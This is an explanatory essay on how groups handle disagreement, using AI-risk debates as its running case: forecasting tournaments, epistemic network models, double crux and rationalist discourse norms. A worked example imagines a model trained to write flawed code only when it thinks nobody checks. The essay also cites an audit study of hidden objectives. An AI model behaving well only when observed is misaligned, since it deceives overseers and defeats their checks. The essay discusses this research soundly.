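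The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics thought that such arguments usually fail in practice, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, but readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary challenged that description. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another suggested that the topic itself explained the difference, because sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while anyone who expects a break with the past needs a theory of why it would happen.

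Both objections are fair, because the project covered only one subject. Rosenberg and colleagues say they want to know whether the same people would divide this way over other issues. They also argue that if the groups disagreed only about facts about AI, new facts should change their minds. But as Chloe, David and Emma showed, people can accept the same new fact and respond differently because they hold different causal beliefs about AI. The sides may well have different epistemic standards, but their failure to converge doesn't prove it.

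### How the forecasts have held up

A September 2025 check of some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, according to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* in the online You On AI Field Guide. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts had expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters.

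The superforecasters' predictions about AI turned out to be too cautious, which weakens one argument for siding with the sceptics. A reader of the institute's summary argued that if a complicated case for AI risk can't persuade smart people with good predictive records, it probably isn't good enough. But those records came mostly from other subjects. The superforecasters' errors don't show that the concerned side is right about extinction, though. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone, especially since the sceptics already expected very powerful AI this century.

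The question about dangerous capabilities runs until the end of 2030, and people may still disagree about the answer then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong complained that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because humans would need a team of engineers to meet it for models that run on specialised hardware. Laboratory results will also be open to dispute, because the crux is about what models can do in the wild, and none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored high on external validity.

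Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove correct. But the participants have recorded how much each answer would change their minds, so once the answers are known, anyone who follows up with them can check whether their views changed as much as they predicted.

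## When does disagreement help a group find the truth?

The forecasters argued for eight weeks and barely changed each other's minds, but people can gain from a disagreement that nobody wins. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued against silencing unpopular opinions. Such an opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes that they can't be wrong. More often, Mill thought, each side has part of the truth. Even when an opinion is completely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and eventually hardly know what that view means.

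Mill thought even settled science should be open to question, because people couldn't be as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been free to question it. If he was right, people have good reason to trust an established fact because others have tried and failed to refute it. They would lose that reason to trust a factual baseline if nobody were allowed to challenge it.

But Mill expected people to agree on more truths as knowledge grew, and on the whole he welcomed this. In his view, people reach agreement on the facts through discussion and don't need to agree before they start.

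### Dividing the work

Mill was concerned with what people may say, but a research community also has to decide how many of its members should work on an idea that most of them think is wrong. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49 until Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all soon change sides. Kitcher thinks each chemist has behaved sensibly but the community has behaved badly, because somebody should still be working on each theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

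Geologists came close to this mistake with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and geologists now accept that the continents move.

Kitcher also works out how a community should divide its labour. Some chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods to choose from, only one of which can work. The chance that n people succeed with a method is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people make a large difference and later ones make less. If there are N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

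n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and one method has a 50% chance of working and the other has a 30% chance. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 49% chance of finding the structure. The formula gives a best split of about 11 chemists on the better method and 9 on the worse one, which raises the chance to 70%.

The chemists in this example agree about everything, including which method is better. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. The community needs people to pursue different methods, whatever they believe. An alignment researcher who gives a rival's plan a 30% chance of success can therefore be glad that someone is working on it.

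But few people want to spend their careers on an idea they expect to fail. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help, because if whoever finds the structure wins a prize, a chemist may do better to choose the less popular method, where she has fewer competitors. With the figures above, prize-seekers would settle at 14 and 6, and the community's chance of success would be 68%, close to the best possible. Honest disagreement can have the same effect, since people who think the unpopular method is better will choose it without a prize.

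### How a group can give up on the better answer

Disagreement matters more when people's beliefs determine what evidence they collect. Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his version, medical researchers have an old treatment and a new one. They know exactly how often the old one works, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse.

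1. Each researcher starts with their own probability that the new treatment is better.
2. Each uses the treatment they think is better. Only those who use the new one produce any useful evidence, because everyone already understands the old one.
3. The researchers share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat this until they are all nearly certain that the new treatment is better or have all gone back to the old one.

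If they all go back to the old treatment, they stay there. Nobody is producing evidence that could change their minds.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers. The new treatment is better, but C and D, the only two who try it, are both unlucky. Each gets a result that had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse.

| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before | After hearing both results |
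|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four are now below 50%, so they abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better and would have tried it again.

Zollman then ran thousands of computer simulations of larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a circle and each saw only the results of their two neighbors. The circles were slower but found the better treatment more often, because a run of bad luck misled only a few researchers at a time. The others kept testing, and their results could eventually correct the mistake.

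In these simulations, the circle helped by preserving a spread of opinion for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that giving researchers extreme starting beliefs could do the same, since stubborn researchers keep testing after others give up. But when he combined stubborn researchers with limited communication, the disagreement never ended and they failed to settle on the better option. Zollman uses "transient diversity" to mean a spread of opinion that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

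### How often this happens

Zollman set the success rates very close together, at 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran his simulations with other numbers (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They used groups of ten, with each researcher trying a treatment 1,000 times per round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the circle's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it vanished.

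Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With Zollman's original success rates and 100 researchers, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, and groups arranged in a circle always found it. But the circles took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, small samples or options of nearly equal merit.

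Alignment research looks like a hard case, because researchers can't yet test their plans on the systems that worry them most. Still, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities resemble these models. They also point out that withholding data is an odd way to deal with a shortage of it. A community could instead encourage some members to keep exploring unpopular options, or require more evidence before anyone drops a theory. Both would preserve transient diversity, which was beneficial in all the models they discuss.

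In his review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity of opinion matters little for easy problems. For difficult ones, he reports that diversity consistently helps in models, and that in several laboratory experiments groups searching for a good solution did better when members had limited information about each other's attempts.

But a community that takes longer to agree also takes longer to use what it has learned. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, note that whatever preserves diversity can also do harm by delaying consensus on a theory that works. Still, a group may need some diversity even after it finds the best option. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, argue that if everyone takes the best current action, they will be slower to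 notice when circumstances change. That is a good reason to keep a few dissenters in a field whose subject changes as quickly as AI does.

### What happens when real people disagree

The researchers in these models share data without discussing it. Psychologists have studied what discussion adds, often with a puzzle called a hidden profile. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know about Yusuf's four strengths. Xenia has six, but each person knows about a different two. Each therefore prefers Yusuf, although together they know enough to see that Xenia is better.

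In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a problem of this kind with four candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members started with different preferences did significantly better, even if all those preferences were wrong. They did better still if one member already favoured the right candidate. Having one dissenter helped about as much as having all three members prefer different candidates.

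The main reason was that groups with dissent discussed the candidates more intensively. They also considered the information in a somewhat less one-sided way. If everyone already prefers Yusuf, nobody has much reason to mention what they know about Xenia.

At the start, the members of every group had only some of the relevant facts in common, and the groups that already agreed on a wrong conclusion did worst. So people can discuss a question productively before they all know the same facts, and agreeing too early can get in the way. But the members had no reason to doubt each other's information and could recognise the right answer once they pooled it, and often neither is true of people arguing about AI risk.

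A group with no dissenter could appoint one. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, but he also advised inventing opponents where none existed. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared real and assigned dissent in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a person who really disagreed, and others included one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The real dissenter stimulated original ideas more than any of the three. Perhaps people feel less need to rethink when they know an objection is part of a role. A panel on AI risk that asks a worried researcher to "play the sceptic" may therefore learn less than one that invites an actual sceptic.

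Disagreement can also help outside the laboratory, though people there may simply fight. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much they contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Teams that balanced committed editors from both sides produced better articles than teams from one side. The difference was clearest in political articles but also appeared in science articles.

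The mixed teams debated longer than teams of moderates, focused more on substance, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies. Those policies require editors to cite reliable sources and represent significant views fairly, so the editors had a procedure for deciding what to include without first agreeing about politics. In the report's terms, they shared epistemic standards. But the study is observational, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of article that attract editors from both sides.

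In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber propose that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge whether to be persuaded. Someone reasoning alone looks for support for what she already thinks, which makes her a poor judge of her own case. In their account, argument between people who disagree helps because each looks for support for a different view and checks the other's arguments more strictly than their own.

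In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then to judge explanations that supposedly came from others. One of these was actually the participant's own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

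Groups can also solve problems that most people get wrong alone. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and have to say which ones they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of this puzzle in 1998, about a tenth of those working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of the groups.

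But once somebody explains why the 7 matters, almost everyone can see that the explanation is right. No explanation settles an argument about whether AI will escape human control in this way, and the forecasters spent weeks on that subject without finding one. Mercier and Sperber's theory gives people a reason to argue with opponents, but a much weaker one when the two sides disagree about which arguments are good.

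### When people stop believing each other's evidence

Everyone in Zollman's model trusts everyone else's results. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes this assumption. All the researchers still see all the data and report it honestly, but each gives less weight to results from people whose beliefs are far from their own. If the beliefs are far enough apart, they ignore the results altogether. This is a fairly natural way to reason, since a colleague who seems badly wrong about the treatment may also run unreliable experiments.

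Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the new treatment is better and another thinks there is a 30% chance. The first tries it ten times and has seven successes, which raises her estimate to 88%. If the second trusted this result completely, his estimate would rise to 68%, narrowing the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 20. But he discounts it, so his estimate rises only to 45% and the gap grows to 43 points. The wider gap makes him trust her next result even less, and he may soon ignore her results entirely.

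With full trust, the simulated groups always reached a consensus. When O'Connor and Weatherall varied the amount of distrust and the other settings, 50% of the simulations ended with the group permanently split, 40% with everyone holding the true belief, and 10% with everyone holding the false one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the percentages depend on the settings. Stronger distrust generally left more people with the false belief. With milder distrust, everyone still agreed eventually, but reaching agreement took two or three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports a similar delay in variations on the model.

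Chloe, David and Emma's views diverged because they disagreed about what a test result would mean. The researchers in this model agree on what a result would mean and disagree only about whose results to believe. An agreed set of facts would help them, but each side discounts the evidence needed to establish it.

O'Connor and Weatherall see the same thing in a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and then needs long-term treatment. Most think the lasting symptoms have other causes, and cite trials in which long courses of antibiotics didn't help. Both sides want to relieve the patients' suffering and can read the same studies. But many doctors in the majority regard those who favor long-term treatment as quacks, and many of those doctors think the majority is serving industry.

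The forecasters showed signs of the same habit, since each side expected to learn most from changes of mind among people like themselves.

Trusting every source isn't a good solution. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists were right to distrust it once they knew what it was doing. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging a source by whether its results consistently differ from most others, rather than by whether its authors share one's beliefs. They also suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. A sceptic who suspects that AI companies exaggerate danger to attract attention could apply the first test by checking whether independent teams get similar results.

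Mill knew that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme. He thought the benefit went mainly to calmer bystanders, who hear both sides. If so, a debate about AI risk may be worth holding even when it drives the debaters further apart, as long as the people who will decide are listening.

### Which basics should alignment researchers share?

Participants in a LessWrong discussion tried to work out what a community should share and where its members should differ. They asked how much background reasoning every alignment research organisation should have absorbed. They considered whether everyone should have read Yudkowsky's collected essays on rationality, or whether Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was enough. Another possibility was "security mindset", the habit of assuming that a system will fail in ways its designers haven't imagined.

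One participant compared the field to Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. In his example, a start-up must get ten general skills right to succeed, such as hiring and interviewing users, and ten details of its own product. Y Combinator wants all its companies to have the same general skills, but since most start-ups fail, it also wants them to try very different products. He thought the difficulty in alignment was separating the fundamentals that any useful research needs from the questions on which researchers really disagree.

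He supported Paul Christiano's research because it shared most of its unusual premises with the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Groups working on algorithmic bias didn't share most of them. But he didn't know whether Christiano and the institute agreed on 10%, 50% or 90% of the steps in their reasoning.

The comparison with start-ups fits Kitcher's argument well, since people who share the basics can still pursue rival plans. But sharing the basics also carries a risk, which an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a research group has a 20% chance of finding a plan that works if its basics are right, and no chance if they are wrong. In the first row of the table, all the groups adopt the same carefully chosen basics, which have an 80% chance of being right. In the second, each group chooses its own basics less carefully, with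 an independent 50% chance of being right.

| | Chance that at least one of 5 groups succeeds | Chance that at least one of 20 groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared basics, 80% likely to be right | 54% | 79% |
| Separate basics, each 50% likely to be right | 41% | 88% |

Sharing the basics is better with five groups but worse with twenty, because adding groups can't help if the shared basics are wrong. Real groups would make many of the same mistakes even if they chose separately, so the second row is too optimistic. Even so, a growing field has more reason to let some members reject the basics, provided others can still tell whether their work succeeds.

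Someone also has to say what the basics are. Another participant pointed out that a person whose views come from years of thinking and discussion may be unable to explain why each part is correct, which makes disagreements about those views hard to settle. The first participant replied that others could still ask him for examples, check his views for consistency and see whether they led to surprising predictions that came true. He promised to return with a guess at what the basics were, but instead wrote a related post about how he made plans to reduce the risk from AI.

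## Which standards of reasoning have rationalist communities tried to share?

The participant who wanted alignment researchers to share some basics never listed them, but other members of the rationalist communities have written lists. These are mostly about how to reason and argue, so people could follow them whether they expect AI to kill everyone or to be harmless.

### Early norms

Many of the norms come from essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, which readers call the Sequences. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007), he asked people to check what each of their beliefs leads them to expect. Suppose two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because nobody hears it. Both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up a crash, so they disagree only about what "sound" means.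 People who argue about whether language models "really understand" can likewise ask what each of them expects the models to do. If one expects models to fail at unfamiliar problems and the other doesn't, they can test them on some.

People who accept this standard can still disagree about who has violated it. Andreessen dismissed the warnings that people like Yudkowsky give about existential risk as untestable, which is much the same complaint that Yudkowsky makes about empty beliefs. Yudkowsky does make predictions, but if the most important one came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it.

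In *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers, and feel that criticising a bad argument for their own side is a kind of treason. A standard logic puzzle in AI research notes that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, and asks whether he was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans aren't. Yudkowsky complained that this example could only distract Republican readers from the logic. He advised writers who needed a political example to take one from the distant past, such as Louis XVI. He didn't tell people to avoid politics altogether, and those who have to discuss AI laws couldn't follow such a rule.

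### Double crux, step by step

The best-known rationalist technique for handling disagreement is double crux. Duncan Sabien, then a CFAR instructor, explained it in an essay that CFAR published in 2016. When two people disagree about a claim, a double crux is a second claim that they also disagree about, and either person would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. For example, one person might support school uniforms because she thinks they stop rich and poor pupils judging each other by their clothes. If her opponent thinks they don't, but would support uniforms if they did, then whether uniforms have this effect is a double crux.

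The technique doesn't require people to agree beforehand on any facts about the subject. CFAR lists its prerequisites as humility, good faith, curiosity and confidence that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. One reader objected that "pupils should wear uniforms" has no objectively true answer. Sabien replied that people often use "should" as shorthand for a more specific claim, and that their partner's first job is to find out which one they mean.

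The procedure has five steps. Suppose Hannah and Luis disagree about whether current training methods, including developers' pre-release checks, would catch a model that behaves well only when observed.

1. **Find a disagreement.** Hannah thinks there is an 80% chance that the methods would catch the model, and Luis thinks there is a 20% chance.
2. **Make it specific.** They agree on a test case. One team secretly trains a model to write flawed code whenever it thinks nobody will check. A second team has a month to find the problem, using only methods that developers already use.
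3. **Look for a double crux.** Each lists their own cruxes before seeing the other's. Hannah has written that models can't reliably tell a test from ordinary use, and Luis has written that they can.
4. **Imagine being wrong.** CFAR calls this step "resonating". Hannah imagines learning that models can recognise any test, and notices that she is still optimistic. She had been assuming that the second team would examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. What she wrote down wasn't a crux after all.
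5. **Repeat.** They try another claim, that researchers can find a hidden rule inside a model that never reveals it in tests. Hannah believes this and would change her mind about the methods if it were false. Luis doubts it and would change his mind if it were true.

Hannah and Luis can now look for evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Hannah will find this encouraging, but Luis can reply that the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show what examining the model alone would achieve. They still disagree, but they could probably design an experiment that both would accept.

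Finding the double crux counts as a success even if nobody checks the answer. *Double Crux*, Sabien's version for CFAR's handbook, says two people have won when they agree to the same if-then statements. Hannah and Luis agree that present methods would catch the model if researchers can find hidden rules, and would fail if they can't. In the report's terms, they now share a causal belief, the type of premise that most often divided the podcast guests on existential risk.

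### What CFAR claims, and what critics dispute

CFAR claims that even clumsy attempts at double crux help people understand each other and reduce conflict, and expects it to help with complicated subjects like existential risk. It also admits that its instructions are weakest on finding cruxes, because instructors hadn't worked out why some people find theirs easily and others can't. The handbook version opens with a warning that the technique rests on informal theories and hasn't been formally studied.

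Sabien defends the good-faith requirement with the example of guessing the colors of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, but someone who guesses white three times in ten, to match the bag, will be right only 58% of the time. Likewise, he argues, people make fewer mistakes if they treat everyone as honest until they have clear evidence otherwise. But this assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A regulator who wrongly trusts one AI company may do more harm than one who wrongly suspects several.

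In *Contra double crux*, the most thorough critique, Lewis (2017) thinks double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people disagree. Someone's view about God or the top rate of tax usually rests on many considerations, and giving up one wouldn't reverse it. Even if each person has a crux, they may not have the same one. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good work. He expected to change his mind if he lost, but saw no reason for Shulman to do the same if Shulman lost.

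Eli Tyre, who taught the technique at CFAR, replied that a belief with many supports can still have a crux. He has many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. But if he learned that he was on the moon, none of them would matter. He thinks people often disagree about assumptions like this without mentioning them, because they take them for granted.

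Lewis also proposed a way to check whether people have found real cruxes. If Hannah would give up her view whenever a crux proved false, she can't be more confident of the view than of the crux:

P(view) ≤ P(crux)

Suppose she is 80% sure that present methods would catch the model, but only 60% sure of her crux, that researchers can find hidden rules. If the crux is false, the methods would fail, so she can't consistently give them more than a 60% chance of success. Either she is overconfident, or she has another reason for optimism, such as the chance that the model will make a careless mistake. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by skilled users would show this inconsistency.

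Lewis thinks people should worry when they find a crux, because it may mean they have given one consideration too much weight. He prefers the way some excellent philosophers argue. Each person offers the considerations that influence them most, and they start with the one that seems most likely to change somebody's confidence. Sabien thought this was about 85% the same as double crux, while Lewis thought about 25%. The difference between the two methods matters for AI risk, where people can agree on every consideration and still weigh them differently.

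A commenter on Sabien's handbook version described a discussion in which several rationalists using the technique searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they needed to learn more about the subject. The commenter compared this to people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without opening a textbook. Dan, a CFAR staff member, said the technique's core use is in cases where examining each other's thinking is among the more promising ways to make progress. Another reader asked what happens when two people have different rules for deciding what to believe. Double crux should lead them back to those rules, but even if both argued in good faith, they would have no shared way to choose between them, which is Fogelin's problem of deep disagreement.

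### Has anyone tested it?

At its workshops, CFAR asked people to find a partner who disagreed with them and try double crux for about 20 minutes. Dan reported that 49% of 124 participants said they had found a double crux. Participants also rated how valuable the conversation was, from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Found a double crux | 61 | 8.08 |
| Didn't clearly find one | 63 | 7.56 |
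| Found a disagreement easily | 86 | 8.14 |
| Had difficulty finding a disagreement | 38 | 7.08 |

Double cruxes may therefore be more common than Lewis expected, though participants decided for themselves what counted as one. But finding one was associated with only half a point of extra value, half as much as starting with a good disagreement. The survey had no comparison group of people who simply talked, and Lewis pointed out that people who paid thousands of dollars for an enjoyable workshop are likely to rate it highly. Sabien accepted that the pressure to conform might explain some of the praise.

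In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the rest how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. Sabien reported that the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But the instructors had told only that group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, so that instruction alone might have caused the difference. CFAR's *May Newsletter* describes a weekend Tyre led in January 2019, at which a dozen mentors practised the technique and tested a new curriculum.

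The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 spent much longer searching for cruxes. They found several, but even the best would be expected to reduce their disagreement only a little. This supports Lewis's view that single cruxes explain little of such disputes, although the project wasn't designed to test CFAR's method.

In a better experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to different techniques and decide beforehand how to measure success. Critics could still object to the comparison group. *Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques* suggests letting people bet on the results of several possible experiments, then running the ones they disagree about most.

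Some researchers now use language models to search for cruxes. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants start with different answers, identify a crux at each turn, revise their confidence and may switch sides. The paper compares this with a debate in which each must defend its original answer. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model script a debate between two forecasters and then extract the "specific factual questions" behind their disagreement. Asking for factual questions could mislead the model if the forecasters mainly disagree about causes or values.

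*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* observed that double crux had hardly spread beyond CFAR's immediate circles, perhaps because people need to see examples. CFAR stopped running regular workshops for some time. It taught a short workshop at a summer camp in June 2025 and then announced a pilot programme of full ones (Kingsley, 2025, *New CFAR Workshop Pilot Program*).

### Ways to show and check confidence

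A less demanding tool is the "epistemic status", a line at the top of many LessWrong posts in which the author says how confident they are and why. *Musings on Double Crux*, for instance, tells readers that its author is thinking out loud and may not endorse what follows. The line helps readers decide how much weight to give a post, but an author can also easily use it to escape criticism.

People who bet on their beliefs can lose money by being overconfident. Suppose Hannah thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control next year, and Luis thinks there is a 30% chance. Luis could pay her $20 now, and she could promise him $100 if it happens. By their own estimates, each would gain $10 on average. If either refuses, that person may not believe the number they gave, though they may also be short of money or dislike gambling.

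Bets about extinction need a different design, because someone who bet on extinction couldn't collect after winning. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030.

People can also check their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their record. If Luis is well calibrated, about 70% of the events he gives a 70% chance will happen. Alexander published predictions on his blog for several years and scored them this way. Measuring calibration takes many predictions, and a good record on elections may be weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

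Caplan also proposed the ideological Turing test, in 2011, to check whether people understand their opponents. In a test about AI risk, a sceptic would answer questions as if he were worried, and people who really are worried would try to tell his answers from those of real believers. He would pass if they couldn't. The forecasters listed the other side's arguments, but nobody tested whether they could pass as opponents. Passing would have been better evidence than the lists that they understood each other.

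For a similar reason, LessWrong gave readers separate votes for a comment's quality and their agreement with it in 2022. A single vote can mean either "this is well argued" or "I agree". Only the quality vote affects how prominently a comment appears. One commenter on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* called another's point extremely insightful and voted it up, though he deeply disagreed with the overall argument and couldn't yet explain why. With two votes, people can encourage a good objection without implying that they agree with it, but they can still mark down a comment's quality because they dislike its conclusion.

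### Should a community write down its rules?

In January 2023, Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a list of guidelines for arguing well. Among other things, he asked people to avoid straightforwardly false statements, separate what they observed from what they inferred, show how confident they are, keep at least two explanations in mind, and let others reword a point they first put badly. Instead of "The model lied," someone following this advice might write, "The model gave a false answer. I'm about 60% confident it did so deliberately, but it may have misread the question." A reader who doubts that models can lie could accept the first sentence and question the second.

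The following month, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his own list, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. He asked people to answer arguments with arguments, never threats, and to avoid methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims. He also wanted communities to reward people for betting, making predictions and changing their minds.

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, objected to the whole idea in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* (2023). Every motor works by the same physical laws, so physicists don't have their own kind of motor. A physicist who recommended a design would use those laws to explain why it works. Davis thought guidelines for discussion needed a similar explanation of how they help people reach the truth. Without one, a community may mistake its manners for the principles of good reasoning.

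He also criticized Sabien's advice to aim for convergence on the truth and to act as if others were doing the same. In a prediction market, traders make money by finding prices that are wrong. The price may converge on the truth as a result, but no trader needs to aim for agreement. Davis argued that people in a discussion also contribute most by saying where they think the discussion has gone wrong. His argument fits Zollman's models, in which groups that agreed too quickly could permanently abandon the better treatment.

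Davis is right that politeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a discussion to find the truth. But people can benefit from a rule before anyone has derived it from first principles, just as drivers can look after an engine without studying thermodynamics. Some of the rules are also easy to justify. For example, if a speaker separates observations from inferences, listeners can judge for themselves how strongly the observations support each hypothesis.

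### What remains when the facts are settled

Alexander doubts that good methods of reasoning will lead people to agree on every question. In *Varieties of Argumentative Experience* (2018), he arranged arguments in a pyramid. At the bottom, people try to shame their opponents or accuse them of breaking the rules of debate. Higher up, they treat a single fact or study as decisive, or demand a standard of proof that they don't apply to their own side. In better arguments, people survey the evidence fairly and work together to define exactly what they disagree about.

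Alexander puts what he calls high-level generators of disagreement at the top. These are the hard-to-state reasons people still reach different conclusions after they understand each other and agree on what the evidence shows. One of his examples is the feeling that citizens who own guns are free, while citizens without them depend on the government's goodwill. Some generators are moral principles. Others are broad expectations, such as that a new regulation will fail because earlier ones did, even if nobody can find a flaw in it. Alexander thinks resolving such differences would probably take at least a lifetime of philosophical work, but that people who reach this level of disagreement can usually understand and respect each other.

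The forecasters seem to have got about this far. Each side knew the other's main arguments, but their broad expectations about powerful new technologies still differed. Sabien hopes two people in this position will eventually reach a fact they can check or an experiment they can run. Alexander's pyramid better describes what happened in the forecasters' project, at least over eight weeks.

### A baseline for newcomers

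LessWrong has also had to decide what people should know before they join in. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the site attracted many new users who wanted to discuss AI but had less interest in its standards of argument. In April 2023, the moderator Raymond Arnold announced that his team would enforce those standards more strictly. Moderators began rejecting more first submissions and limiting how often some users could post.

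The site's *New User's Guide* (2023) says that a submission has a better chance if its author knows the existing arguments on the subject and builds on them. Newcomers may reject a view that is common on LessWrong, but the guide asks them to respond to the arguments for it, for example by showing where they go wrong. The moderators hold newcomers who write about AI to an especially high standard. In 2025, the site also told users who write with the help of a language model to edit the text substantially and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand.

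The guide therefore requires newcomers to know certain arguments but not to accept any conclusion about AI. Biologists may likewise send a newcomer to a textbook, and the requirement spares regular users from explaining instrumental convergence repeatedly. But a biology textbook contains results that nearly all biologists accept, whereas many AI researchers would dispute the arguments on LessWrong. An economist with a good objection may not want to read dozens of essays before making it. Moderators can't easily tell how many such people they lose, because those people never submit their objections.

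### When listeners hear more than the claim

Even people who argue carefully by these rules can offend an audience that follows different ones. LessWrong's decoupling norms let a speaker ask others to judge a claim apart from its implications, while contextualizing norms require the speaker to address those implications. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* gives the example of a philosopher who says that, all else equal, a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder. Other philosophers will understand that she is only comparing outcomes, but listeners in a policy discussion may think she is partly endorsing the murder of old people to save children.

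The post argues that contextualizing norms can be used well or badly. They make it harder to smear a group with true but unrepresentative examples, or to steer a debate with loaded hypotheticals and then claim to be "just asking questions". Decoupling is also useful, because nobody can work through a long argument if listeners treat each step as a recommendation.

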